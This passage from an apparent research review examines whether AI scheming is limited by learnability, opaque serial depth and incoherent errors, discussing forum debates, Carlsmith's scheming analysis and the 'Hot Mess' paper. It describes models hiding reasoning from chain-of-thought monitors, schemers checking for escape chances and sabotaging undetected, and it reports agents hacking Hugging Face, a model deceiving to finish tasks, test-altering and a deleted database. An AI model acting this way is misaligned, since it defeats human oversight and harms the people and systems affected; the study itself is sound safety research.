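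Multiplication is a poor comparison for deception. Longer numbers require more additions, but this doesn't rule out multiplying them in one forward pass, because many of the additions can happen at the same time, and integer multiplication is in TC0. We can therefore infer from a failure on five-digit numbers only what the model's training had produced, not what fits in a forward pass. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* reports that changes to the training method can overcome obstacles that a larger model alone can't. The researchers added a second training signal designed specifically for this task. Multiplication also has only one right answer, while a lie can succeed in many wordings.

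The defender's reply has gaps too. Reasoning that takes six steps in English may take many more in a network, and neither side measured this. A model that predicts a liar's next words can also draw on what the conversation has revealed about the liar's aims, so it may not use similar reasoning to choose its own behaviour.

The sceptic also asked why nobody expects scheming from networks that label objects in photographs, since these also learn about people and machines. The answer was that these networks lack the relevant abilities, such as planning, persuasion and writing code, which developers deliberately train language models to have.

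Finally, the sceptic argued that everything in a transformer reflects its training data, so nothing would lead training to produce complex machinery that stays unused until deployment. The defender replied that the machinery would be in use all along, because the same ability to choose actions that serve a goal could produce good behaviour under supervision and bad behaviour once the model could get away with it. On this account, training only has to produce a capable planner with the wrong goal, not a separate skill of deception. Learning hardness is no obstacle to the planning ability if developers are already training for it.

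### How much fits between two written tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) have since found a way to measure how much reasoning a model could hide. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, they define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing an intermediate step that people can read. They break the network into operations on at most two numbers and count only those that must happen one after another. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time, and then their two sums. Adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of 10.

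The calculated upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models are 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so depth grows much more slowly than size.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure with a more precise rule for which outputs count as readable. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

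$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the text length adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that writes a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

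These numbers are counts of arithmetic operations, most of them inside long sums, not of reasoning steps. In the 60-layer example, each layer accounts for 82 levels of depth. Six steps of deceptive reasoning fit easily if each takes one layer, but only five fit if each takes twelve. Nobody knows how many layers a step takes, so a depth of 4,920 can't settle the forum dispute. It does rule out hidden reasoning that takes thousands of layers in sequence for this model.

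Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another reason to expect that long plans need written steps. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of low depth can't solve a standard class of planning problems in which actions have partly random outcomes. This limit applies to solving every problem in the class, so a model might still handle a familiar situation by recalling a suitable plan. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, networks are much less efficient than the best possible circuit, so a model may fail long before it reaches the theoretical limit.

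All of this depends on the architecture.

| Design | Longest computation without readable steps |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a written chain of thought | One forward pass |
| Network with recurrent layers, which pass a state from token to token | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds vectors back instead of tokens | One forward pass multiplied by the number of latent steps |
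| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit from the size of the network or the length of the text |

If the 60-layer model took 1,000 latent steps, its depth would rise from 4,920 to almost 5 million. Developers may also increase depth less drastically. Sheffield and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They don't know why, but they think a two- or threefold increase in depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

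A computation that fits in one forward pass may still be hard to learn from questions and answers alone, but a model can learn it in other ways. Some researchers train models to do several written steps in one forward pass. A model can also train on another model's outputs. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a shallow model could acquire skills this way that it wouldn't have learned by itself, and they are especially concerned that it could learn to hide messages in a chain of thought.

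That skill would undermine the assumption that developers can see any plan a model writes down. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe tests in which models had trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. But the researchers expect that fine-tuning a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

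### Whether gradient descent can find a search loop

A plan may also require search, in which the model generates options, scores each against a goal and keeps the best. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a forum post from 2025, argues that gradient descent is unlikely to build this kind of search inside a network. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who compares training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex, which they now often satisfy while using contraception. Yudkowsky expects training to similarly give AI systems unintended goals.

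The post objects that the mechanisms differ. Genes build lasting structures, such as neurons, that act many times over a lifetime, so one mutation can start a process that repeats. A transformer uses each weight only once in a forward pass, so every round of a search would need its own copy of the procedure in different layers. It would be a remarkable coincidence if small separate improvements to the weights produced all those copies.

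This is partly right. Gradient descent has trouble finding a solution whose parts are useless until they are all in place, as with parity over a hidden subset. But it changes all the weights together, and an incomplete search can still be useful. One commenter pointed out that if a single step of optimization in one layer lowers the loss, training will reinforce it even when no other layer does anything similar.

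Some experimental evidence also counts against the post. Its author had found a paper on small transformers that appeared to run a version of gradient descent internally, and at first thought this refuted the argument. Another commenter explained that one attention layer can approximate a step of gradient descent with fairly simple weights. The author later partly withdrew the concession, because the paper used a simplified one-layer transformer and very particular problems. The paper is evidence that training can produce some optimization procedures, but not that it readily produces a general planner.

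A chain of thought avoids the difficulty. The model runs the same weights for every token, so it can write down several options, compare them and choose one. The author accepted this but replied that whether a model pursues a goal in its prompt still depends on its training, since the model can refuse. That reply is about which goals models have and no longer addresses whether they can learn to search.

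### The reversal curse

Other critics infer that hidden reasoning is weak from models' failure on a much simpler task. A model trained on sentences like "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. One critic argued that a network that misses this inference is very unlikely to get from "I have goal X" to the specific things it must do to earn reward in training.

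The critic anticipated the objection that better training methods would remove the curse, and replied that hidden reasoning should still be compared with visible ability. Models could already do impressive things in their outputs while failing at an easy inference inside the network. If future systems have a similar gap, their hidden reasoning will remain weak compared with their visible abilities. The critic accepted that models can learn to plan from examples of planning, but claimed that they won't acquire this ability by accident and then use it for purposes far from their training data.

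The reversal curse is weak evidence for this because it concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights. When "A is B" is in the prompt, a model can usually work out that B is A, and much of what a schemer would need to know about its situation could be in the prompt too. The comparison also assumes that one kind of failed inference measures hidden reasoning in general, and that the gap will stay about the same as models improve.

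A reply in the same debate was that the reversal curse is not strong evidence on the point at issue. If models learn flexible planning anyway, the issue is whether using it for another goal would also earn high reward during training.

The model may not have to make the inference. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models will fake good behaviour in training, asked GPT-4 to explain deceptive alignment, an older term for much the same idea. It explained clearly why a model might hide its goals until it had enough power. It could do this because its training text contains the idea, whether or not it could have worked it out alone.

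### The cost of a schemer's extra reasoning

Carlsmith's own version of the argument is more cautious. It allows that gradient descent could produce a schemer, and asks whether training would favour other models because a schemer wastes effort on extra reasoning. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

- The model has to decide that doing well in training will serve its longer-term goal.
- It has to keep checking whether it now has a real chance to escape or take over.
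- It may also undermine its developers before then, for example by inserting security flaws into code, and it then has to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith thinks the decision itself is probably easy. Checking for opportunities could be much harder if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it, like planning a coup in a country where the police watch everyone, control much of the news and keep staging false opportunities. If the model is too cautious, humans have time to improve their safety methods. If it spends too much effort on checking, it does worse at its task and gets less reward. Sabotage is harder still, because doing damage is riskier than only pretending to be loyal.

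Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation the decision alone takes. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can do up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone towards earning reward. However, a schemer's goal might be simpler to represent than the goal the developers intended, and so need fewer parameters. Carlsmith guesses that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. Since this share looks so much smaller, Carlsmith expects the extra computation for reasoning to matter more than the reduction in parameters.

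The comparison is shaky because one figure is a share of computation and the other a share of parameters, and nobody knows how gradient descent trades one off against the other. The 0.1% also depends heavily on how much of the network each step occupies. If each step takes a whole layer, ten steps take up 1% of a 1,000-layer network, but more than a third of the 28-layer example network whose depth Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate. Even that needn't slow down the main task, because a layer does many things at once. Carlsmith acknowledges that some of the reasoning might run in parallel with the task.

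If the model stores the conclusion "do well in training", as the forum defender suggested, it needs even less reasoning because it doesn't have to work the conclusion out again. But Carlsmith notes that gradient descent might then keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then try to do well in training for no further reason, so it wouldn't be a schemer. The result of checking for opportunities is harder to store because it changes with the situation.

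Another argument suggests that networks tend toward short computations even when speed doesn't affect reward. Suppose a ten-layer network can solve a problem with either one circuit spanning eight consecutive layers or two independent circuits spanning four each. The long circuit can start at three different layers. Each short one can start at seven, which gives 49 arrangements. If other things are equal, more weight settings therefore implement the parallel solution. This would count against a schemer that has to reason about its goal before starting on its task. But the argument is based on the number of solutions, and gradient descent isn't a random draw from them.

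Any such preference matters only if training is precise enough for small differences to affect the outcome. Carlsmith warns that a difference of 0.1% could easily be lost among other factors, such as how much room the model has for written reasoning or when its developers stop training. Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but he doesn't find any argument of this type very strong. These arguments may make scheming somewhat less likely, but they don't rule it out.

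### Which behaviours need long or unfamiliar computations

The first premise assumes that a dangerous behaviour requires one particular computation. But several of the behaviours in these debates have quite different requirements, and the experiments suggest different difficulties for each.

| Behaviour | What the model has to do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a lie to get a better result | Make a short inference about what the listener will believe | Low, since ordinary text contains many examples |
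| Waiting for an obvious chance to escape | Repeat one short check in changing situations | Recognizing the chance when it looks unlike anything in training |
| Keeping a false story consistent | Find relevant earlier statements in a growing record | High if the record becomes very long |
| Deciding whether an apparent chance is a trap | Weigh uncertain evidence about the overseers | High, and more computation may not make up for missing evidence |
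| Sabotaging a long project without getting caught | Combine many different actions and explain them | High if the combination or length is new |

One reason lying takes extra effort, according to Carlsmith, is that a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent. A murderer has to do this when asked where they were on the night of the murder, while an innocent suspect can just remember. To stay consistent, a language model has to find the right earlier statements, an operation that often failed on long inputs in the parity and state-tracking experiments. Notes in a fixed format would make this easier, but if people could read the notes, the lie would also be easier to detect.

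Nobody has shown that any of these behaviours requires a computation outside TC0, and most of them are too vaguely defined for such a proof. Deciding what to do under uncertainty can be extremely hard in general, but someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need an optimal plan for every possible world, only a plan that works often enough in the actual situation. A learning-hardness argument therefore has to show that every feasible way of causing the harm is unlearnable.

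Imitation makes the second premise harder to defend. The theorem of Wies and colleagues requires someone to supply the correct steps, and for deception, people have already written many of them down. Novels describe what liars think, histories explain how conspirators hid their plans, and papers on AI risk discuss how a model might behave during training. A model trained on these texts doesn't have to discover the idea of deception by trial and error, even though the texts aren't complete, carefully formatted demonstrations.

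A contributor to the forward-pass debate argued that training data also determine how much deception to expect. Gradient descent would build deceptive reasoning only if it helped predict the data, for example because people in the data hide their political intentions. On this view, a model should deceive about as well as a young human, not like a superhuman schemer. That seems reasonable for a model trained only to imitate, but less so for one also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where deception earns reward.

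Models probably learn short deceptions from text better than they learn long ones. A story may give a liar's reasoning for a single scene, but it rarely includes every decision in a plan that lasts for years. A model that can write a convincing liar doesn't necessarily lie for its own purposes. But imitation does supply some of the abilities needed for scheming, so the argument against scheming has to rely more on the model's goals and less on what it could have learned.

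### Limits at realistic lengths

Whether a plan is "far beyond the training range" depends on the lengths of the tasks the model was trained on, which developers seldom publish. If a model was trained on software projects that take hundreds of actions, an unauthorized plan of a hundred actions may not be outside that range. The combination of steps may still be unfamiliar, but many of the steps, such as reading documentation, running code and recovering from errors, would be the same.

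The theorems don't supply the missing number, because they don't predict the length at which a given model will fail. The controlled experiments give specific lengths, but only for small models trained on narrow tasks. The route-finding model still succeeded about half the time on routes approaching twice its training length. A success rate like that offers little protection if an attacker can try repeatedly without being caught, but much more if a single failure exposes the attempt.

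Developers also have good commercial reasons to remove these limits. Better formats, training on a model's own longer solutions and tools that run code have extended the range of problems a model can solve. Many of these methods are useful for any goal. A file for notes can hold a project plan or a record of lies. A program that splits a large search among several copies of a model can look for errors in a document or weaknesses in a network.

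Not every improvement carries over. In experiments by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, models trained to work recursively on short tasks improved only slightly on benchmarks with a different structure. A harmful plan might differ just as much from the useful tasks that developers trained the model on. The best argument for reassurance is therefore about unfamiliar combinations, and it would be stronger if researchers knew which combinations a real plan requires.

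Trained agents have already carried out long sequences of unauthorized actions, so a general claim that they can't carry out long harmful procedures is no longer tenable. Sheffield and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into another organization's systems generally takes a series of actions that build on one another.

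The incident is weaker evidence on the narrower claims. It doesn't show that the agents went beyond their training range, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how long their training tasks were or how similar they were to what the agents did. It also doesn't test reasoning within one forward pass, because agents act over many passes. And hacking a company isn't the same as hiding a goal throughout training. But anyone who relies on learning hardness for safety now has to explain why the dangerous behaviour they have in mind is harder to learn than what these agents did.

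### When a model fails to extrapolate

A model that can't follow a harmful plan outside its training range may still behave badly there. In the debate under *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, its author argued that a model that generalizes badly will usually produce noise or do something odd but harmless. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to steer particular situations in particular directions, and catastrophic outcomes are only a small part of what could go wrong. For example, it is hard to imagine a change in circumstances that would make a model that usually gives good advice reliably give bad advice.

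One commenter replied that this may describe chatbots but not agents that developers build to pursue goals. Developers want agents to keep working when their first attempt fails, and an agent that does this can also pursue a badly specified goal. If the agent loses focus, software can repeat the goal to it from time to time. The author was not convinced that misunderstanding a goal would lead to catastrophe, and expected developers to continue correcting agents with reinforcement learning after deployment.

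Some of the failures that Zhao and colleagues saw in their letter puzzles were orderly, because the models were correctly following rules that had worked in training. A model that fails to generalize can therefore still be competent at the wrong thing, although this doesn't amount to pursuing a goal. The controlled experiments don't support a general expectation that such failures will be random or that they will be disastrous.

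The rules that developers want models to follow are subject to the same limits. A model may learn to refuse harmful requests in short conversations but not in long ones, or to ask permission before familiar risky actions but not before a new combination of them. In another forum discussion, a researcher described a similar experiment in which reinforcement learning gave a model a strong tendency to complete tasks, and a further round of training then rewarded only honesty. By the end, the model was honest in every training environment, but it still sometimes deceived in the test environments to complete its task.

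Here the unwanted tendency generalized better than the intended one. The researcher suggested that this was because the earlier reinforcement learning had covered many varied tasks. That would fit the route-finding experiments, where broader coverage of a map helped a rule transfer to new maps. So learning hardness does not inherently make a model safer. Whether a limit on generalization helps depends on which has more varied training data and a simpler rule, the harmful behaviour or the safeguard against it.

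### From toy tasks to the probability of deception

The same researcher concluded that learnability theory isn't close to helping estimate the probability of deception. Much of the debate is about which finished model is simpler or faster, but training also has to reach the finished model through a series of useful intermediate stages. Animals evolved eyes instead of cameras because each small improvement to an eye was useful, and there was probably no such path to a camera. Similarly, gradient descent could miss a simple schemer that has no useful partial versions, or find a more complicated one through a series of small improvements.

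Studies of this kind of path use tasks such as parity over a few hidden bits, where researchers know the exact target computation, which partial solutions lower the loss and which examples the network has seen. For scheming, researchers haven't agreed on the computation it requires, don't know which partial solutions would lower the loss, and can't list all the relevant stories, arguments and tasks in a modern training set. Missing even a small part of that data could reverse the prediction, since Abbe and colleagues' graph task became learnable when training mixed easy and hard examples.

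## Whether unreliable long reasoning makes planned misbehaviour unlikely

A model might learn everything a harmful plan requires and still be too erratic to carry it out. This argument is separate from the learning-hardness argument, which is about what training can produce. If most errors in long reasoning are random, a model goes wrong differently each time, so it is unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal over many steps.

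Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called this the hot mess theory. Many fears about AI involve a system that pursues one wrong goal with complete coherence, like a paperclip maker's AI that overthrows governments to build more factories. But humans are intelligent and still undermine their own plans and change their objectives. To test whether intelligence and coherence go together, Sohl-Dickstein had four people list 60 animals, people, institutions and machine-learning models, five others rank the list by intelligence, and six others rank it by coherence. Entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

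A survey like this measures opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in the errors of actual models. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The method is to ask a model the same question many times and compare its answers with one another as well as with the correct one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. For squared errors, the two add up to the total:

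$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

Error-incoherence is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 when its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation among them.

Suppose two models each get 30% of their answers wrong on a test with four options per question. Model A is always right on seven questions out of ten, and on each of the other three it gives the same wrong answer every time. Model B is right 70% of the time on every question and picks each of the three wrong options 10% of the time. If we write each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, a wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it differs from the correct answer in two places. Both models therefore have an average squared error of 0.6.

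| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30% | 30% |
| Squared bias | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Model B's average answer puts 0.7 on the right option and 0.1 on each of the other three, so its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is variance.

With this scoring, error-incoherence also depends on accuracy. If model B improved to 90% accuracy and still spread its mistakes evenly, its error-incoherence would rise to 93%, even though its mistakes would be no more random. Hägele and colleagues mostly report a version based on cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They found similar patterns with both versions.

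The name of the measure caused much of the later dispute. RobertM's main complaint in the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) is that the technical definition of "incoherent" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, and that the paper and its publicity shift between the two. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. One commenter compared this to an old habit in AI research of naming a program after a human trait and then announcing discoveries about the trait.

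The researchers accepted part of this. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and that they had not studied two other kinds of coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. Their revised blog post now refers to incoherence in errors.

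### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main experiments were run in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All are well behind the models of late 2026. The tests were two multiple-choice exams (GPQA, with graduate-level science questions, and the broader MMLU), software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off.

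Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question. For each exam question, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and drew three answers with each set. They let the commercial models give a probability for every option, so that an uncertain model did not have to guess. On SWE-bench, they ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which automated checks the repaired software passed.

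On all these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding, and RobertM accepts that they could have honestly reported this finding alone.

But this finding is a correlation, and question difficulty could explain it, since harder questions also take longer to answer. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench for attempts with more actions.

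Another forum critic was not convinced that this removes the effect of difficulty. For many questions, a short and plausible line of reasoning can lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model wrote them. The critic accepts the correlation but argues that an experiment can't support a conclusion about models if a property of the questions would produce the same data. An attempt that goes wrong early may also run long because the model is trying to recover, in which case the confusion causes the length.

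Hägele and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they varied the amount of reasoning themselves, using the setting that commercial models offer. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Asking a model to reason longer therefore doesn't seem to make its errors less consistent. The researchers suspect that larger budgets give a model more room to backtrack and correct itself, but the companies don't publish how the settings work.

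Combining answers had a much larger effect. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging model B's answers in groups of 32 would reduce its variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 11%.

### Larger models

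The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how much reasoning they took and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made more consistent errors on the easier groups but less consistent errors on the hardest group, because bias there fell faster with size than variance did. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models' errors did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions.

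RobertM objects to the paper's abstract, which says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", although in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it rose only on the hardest of the five groups in each exam, and RobertM thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. One of the researchers replied that the relationship was clearly positive in two of three settings. But those two are the survey of 15 people and an experiment with tiny models, so the evidence from actual language models is mixed. The revised blog post makes the safer claim that making models larger doesn't reliably make their errors more consistent.

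In the experiment with tiny models, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and was shaped like a long, narrow bowl. The models learned to predict the next step from the current position, using data from 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. In the tests, each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, building on its own predictions. The test runs were shorter than the training runs, so any failure comes from accumulated error rather than unfamiliar length.

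Error-incoherence rose along these runs for every model. Larger models followed the correct path for longer, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Because the models always chose the most likely token, the variance must come from the different starting points. It therefore doesn't measure how much repeated answers to one question differ.

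RobertM argues that the experiment provides almost no evidence about misalignment. The small models had a high bias because they could not follow the path, not because they were inclined to go somewhere else. A commenter defended the experiment as at least some evidence that models learn the right target first. It is hard to give that defence much weight, because the training data contained only one target and demonstrated it perfectly. The worry about misalignment concerns training data that fit several goals, as Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles fitted several rules.

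Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves through a huge space of possible states, and almost none of the systems one could define on such a space optimize a fixed goal. RobertM replies, in a passage written by Claude, that almost none of those systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. One of the researchers agreed and said the point was that developers have to work hard for every such property. The researcher thinks AI companies try to lower total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

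That reply is hard to reconcile with the main finding. If variance makes up 80% of the error on long tasks, removing all the bias would lower the error by only a fifth. A company that wants large improvements on long tasks would therefore have to make its models more consistent, whether or not it measures consistency separately.

### From random errors to unlikely plans

The best argument for the reassuring inference came from a commenter under RobertM's post. Some researchers expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a model would competently pursue the wrong outcomes, so its failures should be consistent. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and it learned to travel to the right instead. If the failures of advanced models turn out to be mostly random, this picture becomes less likely. The commenter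 considered the paper extremely weak evidence but thought it pointed in a clear direction.

Error-incoherence, however, measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance makes up at least 99.9% of its error, but the model is almost always right and is presumably very capable. One of the researchers replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and over time.

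This is true only if the tests include the situations where the goal would matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly except on one question in a million, where it always does the same harmful thing. Its average bias is tiny, and random slips elsewhere could easily make up nearly all of its measured error. A schemer that waits for a real chance to escape would look like this. The researcher said that a deceptive schemer would produce failures dominated by bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. RobertM replied that such a model could look "incoherent" but friendly while anyone is measuring it. Both claims can be true, because the bias would appear only once the model acted.

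Benchmark mistakes are also weak evidence about a model's goals. A model that picks the wrong option in a physics question isn't pursuing anything, and a schemer would have no reason to get the question wrong consistently. The questions about being switched off are more relevant. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 alternated between two opposing answers on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it had some of the highest variance in the set. This inconsistency suggests that the model had no settled view on that question, but what a model writes in a questionnaire may differ from what it does as an agent.

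The measure also compares separate runs, while a plan takes place within one. If ten agents each adopted a different harmful objective at the start and pursued it competently to the end, their error-incoherence would be high because their outcomes would have little in common, yet all ten would have carried out a plan. The commenter who defended the paper thought that such agents would be unstable, because a system that loses track of its objective would soon pick another. But an agent that keeps its earlier text in its context can reread its objective there. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in a conversation make further mistakes more likely, so errors may be more alike within a run than across runs, though Hägele and colleagues did not measure this.

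Some variation is useful to an agent. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, and another commenter pointed out that the measure would count a perfect player's choices as noise. An agent trying to get into a protected system might also do better by varying its approach.

Hägele and colleagues treat goals that training rewards as a separate problem. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful error of the second kind. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that this second kind of error would come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to alter the tests, and would do so more consistently as it became more reliable. They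 conclude that research on such cases becomes relatively more important.

Agents can also correct errors, which weakens the inference further. An agent whose plan works only 37% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, if early failures don't stop it. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging many attempts is often impractical for agents because their actions can be irreversible. But software agents can easily repeat much of their work, such as writing and running code. Retries and votes reduce random error but would leave a consistently wrong goal in place, just as averaging left o4-mini's bias unchanged. Whatever their error rates, OpenAI's agents completed the long series of actions needed to break into Hugging Face.

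An incoherent system can still be powerful. A large organization, for example, can cause serious harm even while its departments work against one another. One commenter under RobertM's post agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub similarly suggested, in response to Sohl-Dickstein's essay, that it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is.

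### Accidents on long tasks

The experiments are better evidence about accidents than about planned misbehaviour. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue. In their illustration, an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They also cite a 2025 case in which an AI coding tool deleted a software company's database. Nobody can tell from one such event whether bias or variance caused it, because that requires running the same task many times.

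If outcomes vary more on longer tasks, a successful trial is weaker evidence about the next attempt. Suppose an agent causes serious damage in 2% of its runs. A developer who tests it 30 times has a 55% chance of seeing no serious damage, but 10,000 runs in deployment would cause about 200 accidents. Long tasks therefore need more repeated tests than short ones, as well as safeguards that don't depend on predicting the particular mistake, such as backups and approval before an irreversible action.

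Which other safeguards would help depends on why the outcomes vary. A further forum critic argues that Hägele and colleagues pool at least three kinds of failure:

- The model reads an important instruction early on but no longer uses it thousands of tokens later.
- It never looks for information that would have revealed the danger, although one question or tool call would have been enough.
- It takes everything relevant into account and still chooses the harmful action, because its values are wrong for that situation.

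The critic proposes experiments to tell these causes apart. If repeating the instruction just before the decision prevents the harm, the model had lost track of the instruction. If a prompt or tool for requesting information prevents it, the model had failed to look for information. Any harm that neither change prevents comes from a problem with the model's values. The critic expects lost instructions to account for most of the rise in error-incoherence with length, and problems with values to be rare so far, but has not reported any results.

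The prediction fits findings by Anil and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues on the difficulty of using the right information in a long text. But a model that never checks for danger may cause the same accident every time, which would count as bias even if the model had no harmful goal.
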